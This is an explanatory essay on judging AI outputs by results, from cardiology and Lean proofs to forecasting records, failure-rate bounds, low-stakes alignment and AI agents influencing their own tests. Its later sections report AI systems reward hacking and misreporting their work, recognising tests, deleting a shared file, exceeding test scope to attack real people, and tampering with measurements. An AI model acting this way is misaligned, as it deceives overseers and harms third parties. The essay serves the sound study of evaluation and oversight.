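Despite all these complications, cardiology is a fairly easy field in which to judge an AI by results. A network flags a weak heart, someone scans it, and there is an answer within weeks. People now ask general AI systems for mathematical proofs, predictions, research, business plans and opinions on new laws, and some of these have no equivalent of the scan. Six conditions made the approach work in cardiology:

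1. The question was narrow. A patient's ejection fraction is either above 40% or it isn't, and researchers could fix the cutoff before they looked at any results.
2. Someone could get the answer without trusting the AI. An ultrasound measurement doesn't depend on the network's output.
3. There were many similar cases, so researchers could count errors instead of arguing about individual patients.
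4. The delay was short: days or weeks for a scan, and a year for the Swedish predictions of sudden death.
5. Errors were tolerable while the researchers counted them. A false alarm usually meant an unneeded ultrasound.
6. The model stayed the same. In the four-site US study, the researchers fixed the software and its threshold beforehand, so the results applied to the version they had tested.

Few other outputs meet all six conditions, but some don't need to. Cardiology needed many similar cases and a fixed model because a network's record with past patients is only useful if the next patient is much like them and the network hasn't changed much. If people can check each output before they rely on it, the model's record hardly matters.

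### Proofs and counterexamples

In 1769, Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Two centuries later, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found an exception by computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

These numbers were hard to find, but anyone with a calculator can check them in a minute. The check would be just as valid if they had come from an AI that was wrong about everything else.

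Most proofs take much longer to check, and mathematicians have to take many of each other's results on trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how Lean, a program introduced in 2013, reduces it. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A small trusted part of the program, the kernel, does the checking (Subramanian, *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, 2026), so nobody needs to trust whatever produced the proof.

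But someone still has to make sure that Lean checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use the program, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement in the code is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

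This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and Lean would reject every attempt. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the conditions mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would satisfy them, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

Reading the statement can itself be a big job. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Xena reports that the file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is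 that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is some evidence, because the theorem would be false if a definition had accidentally left a group off the list. But a definition that let too much onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so people should still read the 5,600 lines. That is about 2% of the code, so it is much less work than checking everything.

The code may also prove less than the paper that comes with it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, so the danger is mainly that readers assume it does.

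The same caution applies to six papers that OpenAI posted in December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also matches the standard sphere smoothly. One exception would disprove it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one. That Lean proof does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many exceptions.

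Running the checker also takes some care. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. These problems are real but much more manageable than judging an AI's argument by whether it sounds convincing.

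### Forecasts

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Their credentials didn't reveal who was right. One remedy is to ask each forecaster for the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, then score the answers once that date has passed. This works for a machine as well as for a person, because nobody has to follow the forecaster's reasoning.

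AI forecasters now have a substantial record of this kind. In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about events in the following months. Metaculus also compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is well within what chance would produce. The four best individual forecasters that summer were still human, but in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

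That win also shows why forecasters should be judged on many questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15% in July. One contest can't show whether that estimate was too low or whether it was right and an unlikely event happened. Out of 50 events that they rated at 15%, seven or eight should happen. If 15 did, the forecasters would almost certainly have been underestimating.

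A long run of successes also needs a sensible comparison. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a company's AI beat analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings 40 times out of 50. Most large American companies report earnings somewhat above the analysts' estimates, so a program that just added a few cents to every estimate could beat the analysts more than half the time. The AI's score should be compared with that program's rather than with coin tosses, which would produce a score that good about once in 84,000 attempts. Similarly, an ECG network should outperform a guess based on the patient's age.

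Comparisons with people can also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer models.

AI forecasts have the strongest record on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026) asks in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* how far this success extends. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. Questions about causes are harder still. If the economy does badly after a party wins, the party may have won because the economy was already bad. The same confounding made defibrillators look too effective in the Swedish records, and waiting for the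 outcome doesn't remove it.

The institute is trying to study this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. They can then test AI forecasters' answers to causal questions against the measured effects, though only for questions about the game.

Even experienced forecasters can have blind spots. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year, but AI did solve one. Forecasts of distant events have a simpler problem, because their results take years to arrive. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human expert said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring,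 but they may have relied on the same articles, and nobody can score their forecasts for another 14 years.

### Research that a computer can run

If an AI invents a way of training other AIs, people can run it and measure whether the trained models do better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test of this kind, InnovationEval, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but that the models had never seen. Each model was given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

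Neither method came close to matching the human one. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models described their work too favourably in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept good results, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

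The trick works because training involves chance. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of 20 runs will show a gain of nearly 1.9 points. Someone else can correct for this by running the finished method again several times and counting every run. The Swedish sudden-death team did something similar when it held back 40% of its data to test the finished model.

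New runs can show whether a method works, but they can't test a research paper's claims that the method is new or its explanation of why it works. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score on the task by building on a partial copy of the published method, which it did not mention. Running its code would not have revealed this, so Epoch's staff had to read the code and the transcripts. Owen and Bye point out that having to check everything this carefully makes AI less useful for research.

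More open-ended research may not even have a score to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence of AI progress in research comes from narrow tasks with easily verifiable answers. Its two case studies instead gave AI the central questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded its work. They knew the subject unusually well, but their grading is still human inspection, which will be reliable only while such experts understand more than the AI does.

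### Advice, policy and long-term safety

Tasks that are easy to grade are not a fair sample of what people want from AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason why AI does better on benchmarks than at real work. The best models scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. This is the selective labels problem again, because AI developers know the right answer mainly for tasks that somebody found a way to score.

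| Output | How to check it without trusting the AI | Similar cases | Delay | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ECG flag for a weak heart | Ultrasound | Thousands | Days or weeks | Usually an unneeded scan |
| Machine-checked proof | Lean, and a person who reads the statement | Not needed | Hours to weeks | A false belief about mathematics |
| Forecast for the next few months | The event itself | Hundreds | Months | Depends on who acts on it |
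| New training method | Fresh runs | Few, because runs are expensive | Days or weeks | Wasted computing |
| Advice on national policy | Rarely possible | Few | Years | Can be large and hard to undo |
| Assurance that an AI will stay safe for decades | Not possible in time | None | Decades | Possibly irreversible |

Suppose an AI advises a government to stop exporting some technology to a rival country. Ten years later the rival's industry is weaker. The ban may have weakened it, or a recession may have, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban. Only a handful of past bans resemble this one. By then the AI that gave the advice is long out of use, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about its successors.

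People can test parts of such advice. The AI might predict that the rival's output will fall by a tenth within a year, and a good record on many such predictions is a reason to take its factual claims seriously. But output after a year is a surrogate endpoint, and the drugs in CAST improved their surrogate endpoint while increasing deaths. The advice also depends on how the government weighs lost trade against security, which no outcome can settle.

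An assurance that an AI will never act seriously against people's interests fails almost every condition. It isn't narrow, since people disagree about what would count as a violation. Lean can't help much for the same reason, since someone would first have to define "people's interests" formally. By the time the outcome is known, it may be too late to act on the result.

### How much a clean record proves

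It might seem that safety could at least be tested by running an AI many times and seeing whether anything goes wrong. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

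After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. An AI that failed on average once in 1,000 runs would have about a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure, and one that failed more often would have a smaller chance.

That bound still allows 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. To lower it to 1 in a million, the developer would need three million runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 runs would have raised the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

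The formula also requires independent runs. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 situations repeated 30 times each, and a given situation either always causes the failure or never does, the repeats add no information. The test then has only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3%, thirty times higher than 3,000 independent runs would give. A set of forecasting questions about the same war would not be independent either.

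Failures in use may not be independent either. Millions of people can use copies of one model, and an unusual piece of news or a software update could trigger the same mistake in every copy on the same day. An AI that works perfectly for 999 days and fails on every request on the thousandth has the same average failure rate as one that fails on one request in 1,000, scattered over time. But the first could do far more damage, and a test on any ordinary day would miss the problem.

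Conditions must also be the same in testing as in use. If an AI never fails on routine tasks but fails on half the tasks of some unusual kind, and 1% of real tasks are of that kind, it will fail on average once in 200 tasks. A tester who drew 3,000 tasks at random from real use would see about 15 failures, but one who wrote 3,000 routine tasks would see none and report an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate.

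A new model also changes the conditions. While Epoch was finishing its report on InnovationEval, developers released newer models than the ones it had set out to test. Some evidence about an old model probably carries over to its successor, but the 3/*n* formula can't show how much, so strictly the count goes back to zero. The formula is also valid only if the AI behaves the same way under test as it does in use.

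A good average is least useful for a single irreversible decision. If an error costs $100, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 costs 10 cents per decision, which a business can treat as an ordinary expense. If an error would kill a million people, the same rate means 1,000 expected deaths from a single decision. No one would have 3,000 earlier decisions of that kind to count, so evaluators would have to rely on simulations or smaller decisions and hope that the AI acts the same way when the decision is real.

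Errors in cardiology can be irreversible too. The drugs tested in CAST caused deaths, but doctors learned from the trial, so medicine as a whole could recover from the mistake.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano builds a research programme on this difference. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He defines a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the average matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before people can correct it. Christiano calls the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes", and *low vs high stakes alignment*, a personal note on the idea, calls it high stakes.

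Distributional shift, a change in the kind of cases the AI receives, is much less worrying when the stakes are low. The AI may do badly on the new cases for a while, but it improves once its developers retrain it on them. The remaining problem is finding a good objective, so that retraining pushes the AI in the right direction.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *T* be the number of decisions and ρ the most that any one of them can cost, assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards. Let *k* be the number of decisions that pass before the AI can learn from a given one. The goal is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned AI, to grow no faster than:

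ρ × *k* × √*T*

The average shortfall per decision is then at most a constant times ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as *T* increases. Suppose each decision can lose at most $1, *k* is 100, and the constant is 1. After 10,000 decisions the bound on the average loss is $1, which is no help, since no decision can lose more than that. After a million it is 10 cents, and after 100 million it is one cent. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this type for simpler kinds of learning. Christiano argues only that something similar is likely to hold for neural networks.

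The bound is meaningful only if ρ*k*, the damage the AI could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. This is hard to achieve for a popular system. If it makes a million decisions a day and retraining takes a month, *k* is 30 million. If each decision could do $10 of damage, ρ*k* is $300 million, so a large number of seemingly trivial decisions may not be low-stakes.

One objection is that the definition leaves out the scenarios that worry people most, in which an AI does something sudden and irreversible. Christiano replies that low stakes can still be frightening. In a world with so many safeguards that any big change took thousands of small steps, AI could still make things steadily worse if people didn't understand the steps. That is a good reply, but it also shows that the low-stakes assumption limits the harm from each error without giving anyone an independent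 way to recognise one, such as the ultrasound that cardiologists had.

Christiano acknowledges that slow feedback causes a related difficulty. The best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years, so developers can't calculate how good each decision was and must use the best estimate available at the time. The AI can then keep making the same mistake through many rounds of retraining.

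A commenter on the essay is more optimistic, arguing that current methods are good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, even without a formal proof. The InnovationEval results are evidence against this. Little was at stake beyond some computing time, yet the models inflated their scores in ways that their transcripts show they recognised. Epoch staff caught this by reading the transcripts closely, so developers could train against that particular trick, but close reading gets harder as the work gets more advanced.

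A more basic objection is that someone has to decide whether a situation is low-stakes before the results come in. This is easy for an ECG network, because the flag leads to a scan. It is much harder for an AI agent that edits a company's software, where thousands of changes may be harmless and one may expose every customer's data. The requirement that no AI can seize resources quickly is harder still to establish, because it is itself a safety claim that results can't test in time.

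People have some control over the stakes, though. A hospital limits the harm from false alarms by scanning a flagged patient before anyone considers surgery. Developers can likewise lower ρ by requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and lower *k* by releasing a new system to a few users at a time, so that it makes fewer decisions before anyone finds its mistakes.

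## AI systems that can influence their own tests

An ECG network turns a list of voltages into a score. The same recording gets the same score in an archive study, a trial or an ordinary clinic, and the network cannot change what the ultrasound machine measures. A technician who has seen a high score may be more inclined to record weak heart function, but researchers can prevent that by hiding the score.

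An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Its inputs include instructions, files and replies from other software, which can contain signs that it is being tested. Its actions can change the thing a tester measures. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scored well more likely to happen again, so scores similar to the test's have often shaped an agent's behaviour before anyone tests it.

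*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that people test a system to predict how it will behave afterwards. Universities, for example, use entrance exams because they expect a good score to predict success in a degree. An exam would predict much less if applicants could get the marks without learning the subject, worked honestly only while an examiner was watching, or altered their own results. AI agents can do something comparable in each case.

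### Reward hacking

The models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval were probably reward hacking when they repeated training runs and kept the good results. Training against a measure can make reward hacking more common and the measure less informative.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 programming tasks and an automatic check passes 110 of its answers. Of these, 100 are real solutions and 10 only fool the check, so 91% of the passing answers are real solutions. Developers then train the agent to pass more often. Its real solutions rise to 200, but it also learns a trick that fools the check on half of the other 800 tasks, so 600 answers now pass. The pass rate has risen from 11% to 60%, while the share of passing answers that are real solutions has fallen from 91% to 33%.

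An ECG network can learn shortcuts too, such as recognising the make of the machine. But its output still has to match an ultrasound result it can't influence, so a shortcut works only as long as it correlates with the disease.

Cheating has already greatly inflated some published scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In cardiology's terms, a pass had a positive predictive value of 63%, meaning that 63% of passes were achieved without cheating. The inflation varied by model, reaching a factor of five for some, so the scores were unreliable even for ranking the models.

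Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and Kouremetis found cases in four models where the instructions increased cheating.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 controlled, preregistered experiments on how cheating starts and spreads when AI agents work together. The experiments used 20,111 agents built from six leading models, and the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated after being told that any work passing the visible tests would count. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted,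 94% cheated.

Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

The 33% rate does not apply to everyday work, because an agent could reasonably take the instruction about visible tests as permission to cheat. The comparisons between groups are more informative, since the agents differed only in what they had seen. They suggest that a developer who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often a team will cheat. They also undermine the 3/*n* rule, which requires independent runs.

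### Cheating rates in December 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A program that measured only the free space would have given the agent full marks.

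| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

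The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too big to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, so the runs are not independent. An agent that behaved well in all 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to roughly 12% of similar ones. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

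The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the transcripts. Because that model may have missed cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried so persistently to get the answer by other means that it set off a security alert.

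Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules, and its definition of cheating doesn't require intent to deceive. But even without that intent, cheating can produce a result that misleads the people who rely on it.

### Evaluation awareness

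Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often do this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or inconsistent replies from simulated software can reveal a test. Evaluation awareness requires only that the model's behaviour depends on such signs, not that the model is conscious.

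Suppose an AI does something harmful in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 1%. They could correct for this if they knew what share of tests it recognised, but they usually don't. Recognising tests also weakens the evidence from a record with no failures. If an AI completed 3,000 runs without a failure, but had recognised 2,700 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 would be evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

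Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness by looking inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviews each transcript from a behaviour audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

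The 43% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 would have misbehaved in 43% of cases if it had taken them to be real. Its choice might have been harmless, or the same kind it would make in use. cheema thinks the main gap is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This criticism seems right, because a model that always recognised tests but behaved the same regardless could still be tested perfectly well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation of its safety case that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

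Developers could run a randomised experiment to estimate how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. They would write two versions of a task, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as possible, and randomly assign each run to a version. But if the model recognised the realistic version as a test too, the experiment would find no difference, and the developers might wrongly conclude that awareness doesn't matter.

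Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In a cybersecurity test, AISI had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

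Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the most serious case of this behaviour for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model had attempted to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. The researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it again. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such an attack as important evidence of how a model treats real people, even if the model took its targets to be part of the exercise. The targets in the original incident were in fact real. They found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though less often. The advice is sensible because a model that can reach a convenient conclusion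 on bad grounds during a test could do the same in real use.

### Measurement tampering and the diamond in the vault

Measurement tampering means making an indicator look good while the facts are bad. It is often a form of reward hacking, but not all reward hacking involves a false measurement. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to reduce the number of patients who die on its wards. The agent could have dying patients moved to a hospice, which would lower the count but keep it accurate. If it edited the death records instead, the count would be false. A better measure, such as deaths anywhere within 90 days, would expose the transfers, but it wouldn't expose falsified records if the agent could edit the data for that measure too.

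Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a hard version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that operates a complicated vault to protect a diamond. The owners can't follow everything the machinery does, so they watch the diamond through a camera. The AI includes a predictor, which takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The owners choose the actions whose predicted video looks best.

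Suppose that one series of actions lets a thief take the diamond and leave something in front of the camera that makes the video look exactly as if the diamond were still there. The predicted video looks fine, so the owners may choose those actions. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor may have had to represent the theft in its internal calculations. That information is the latent knowledge, and the problem is how to extract it.

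The obvious approach is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The owners can supply correct answers for cases they understand and reward the reporter for matching them. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well:

- One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

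If the owners train on 1,000 cases in which the camera is working properly, both reporters get all 1,000 right. If the reporters then face 50 cases of tampering, the translator gets all 50 right and the imitator gets all 50 wrong. Holding back some of the original cases for a final test wouldn't help, because both reporters would pass it. The owners don't know the right answers for the cases that would separate the two. Cardiology's selective labels problem was milder, because someone could have scanned the patients doctors had passed over.

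Adding more cameras and sensors makes tampering harder, since the AI has to fool all of them consistently, but a capable enough AI could still do so. Training would find the translator first if it were simpler than a model of what a person would say, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that it might not be. The predictor may represent the vault in terms very unlike human ones, and translating those could be harder than modelling a person's answers.

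"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that would work in the worst case imaginable, so it rejects a proposal if even one counterexample goes unanswered. Real networks may learn the translator most of the time, and the thought experiment is not evidence about how often they don't. It does show that good performance on checkable cases isn't enough to establish that a network has learned the translator.

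### Are newer models better behaved?

There is good evidence that cheating is becoming less common in some companies' models. In Gray Swan's tests, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, all far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though these models may differ in ways other than age.

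A search of about 481 million transcripts also suggests that serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched the transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

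That is reassuring about break-ins of this kind, but most of the 481 million runs offered no opportunity for one, so dividing 4 by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests where Anthropic thought internet access was possible, had found three cases, or one in 47,000. It had overlooked the group of transcripts that contained the fourth. The larger search also did not cover ordinary cheating inside a test, which can be common even when break-ins are rare. Kouremetis makes a similar point about earlier audits of cybersecurity tests. One had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs, but in his own audit 37.1% of passes involved cheating.

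AI systems could also behave better in tests because they have become better at recognising them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the kind of situation that led to the incident, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

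The share of audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5. Even if every extra case had prevented a cheat, the cheating rate would have fallen only from about 14% to 10%, but it fell to 4%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from something else. This rough estimate assumes that awareness was as common in Gray Swan's scenarios as in Anthropic's audits, and that it affected both models' behaviour to the same degree. Nobody has established either assumption.

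AISI found no clear tendency across developers for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concludes that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable the model is. This is encouraging because developers control the training. AISI also warns that the same rate of cheating could become more dangerous, since a more capable model may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. AISI researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anthropic has also become more cautious, and its *System Card* (2026) for its September models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after the incidents.

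### Which of cardiology's safeguards still work

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, much as the Swedish sudden-death team kept its lockbox closed, so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. Secrecy still protects against memorised answers and researchers who tune a system to one test. It doesn't help if the agent can recognise new items as a test, or if they use the same weak scoring program as the old ones.

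Independent records are more reliable when an AI system can influence its own tests. The Swedish death certificates were useful partly because the doctors who filled them in had never seen the network's score. If the system is an agent, the record must also be kept where the agent can't alter it, by people who don't depend on the agent for their information. In the vault example, a person can walk in and touch the diamond instead of relying on the camera. If the owners did this on a random 5% of nights, they would have about a 95% chance of catching a trick that the AI used on 60 nights, but they probably wouldn't notice a single theft until too late.

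*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) includes deliberate shortcuts in its tasks that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them, so no person or other AI has to judge whether the agent cheated. However, the method reliably detects only the shortcuts that the designers put there.

Silent deployment is much less useful for testing agents that take a series of actions. It worked for EchoNext because each result was complete in itself. It would also suit an AI that gives a single answer, and real inputs would contain fewer signs of a test. But an agent's second action depends on what happened after the first. If testers store the first action instead of carrying it out, they have to invent the reply, and invented replies can reveal the test to the agent.

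Randomisation still keeps the groups comparable, since an agent can't choose which group it is in. A trial in ordinary working conditions, like the Kenyan one, gives an AI little reason to treat the work as a test. But the result would apply only to the AI's behaviour during the trial. An agent could pass and then behave differently once it had more access or less supervision.

Inspectors can also choose at random which tasks to check. If they choose after the agent has finished, nothing in a task can reveal that it will be inspected, because nobody has chosen it yet. For an agent that cheats on 1% of its tasks, a thorough check of 300 finished tasks picked at random has a 95% chance of including at least one cheat. To avoid being caught, the agent would have to behave well on every task that might be inspected. Inspectors find harm this way only after it has happened, so the method suits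 work whose errors can be reversed. The method also depends on inspectors recognising a cheat when they look closely. If they can't, they may need process supervision, which means supervising how the agent works as well as what it produces.

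## Overseeing outputs whose results come too late or never

A government that asks an AI whether to ban an export has to decide long before anyone can tell whether the advice was good. Officials can still examine the AI's reasoning, have a second AI argue the opposite case, look for contradictions, or ask specialists about the parts they know. All of these methods rely at some point on human judgment, which can be fooled. But researchers can test each method on questions whose answers they already know and count how often it leads people to a wrong answer.

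### Supervising the reasoning

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought (2022) contrast two ways of supervising AI. Developers can adjust a system based on its results, or they can judge whether each of its steps makes sense. People already trust some things because of the process behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well, even though no telescope like it had flown before.

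Developers supervise an AI this way by splitting a long task into short ones that a person can judge separately. If someone asks whether iron supplements would help them, one part of the system might search for studies, another might check whether each was randomised, and a third might combine those that pass. This works even if nobody will ever learn the result, and the AI gains nothing by gaming a measure of results. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers will be tempted to retrain the whole system on results anyway, because that almost always improves the score on any one measure. A reader of Ought's essay objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying the desired outcome more carefully.

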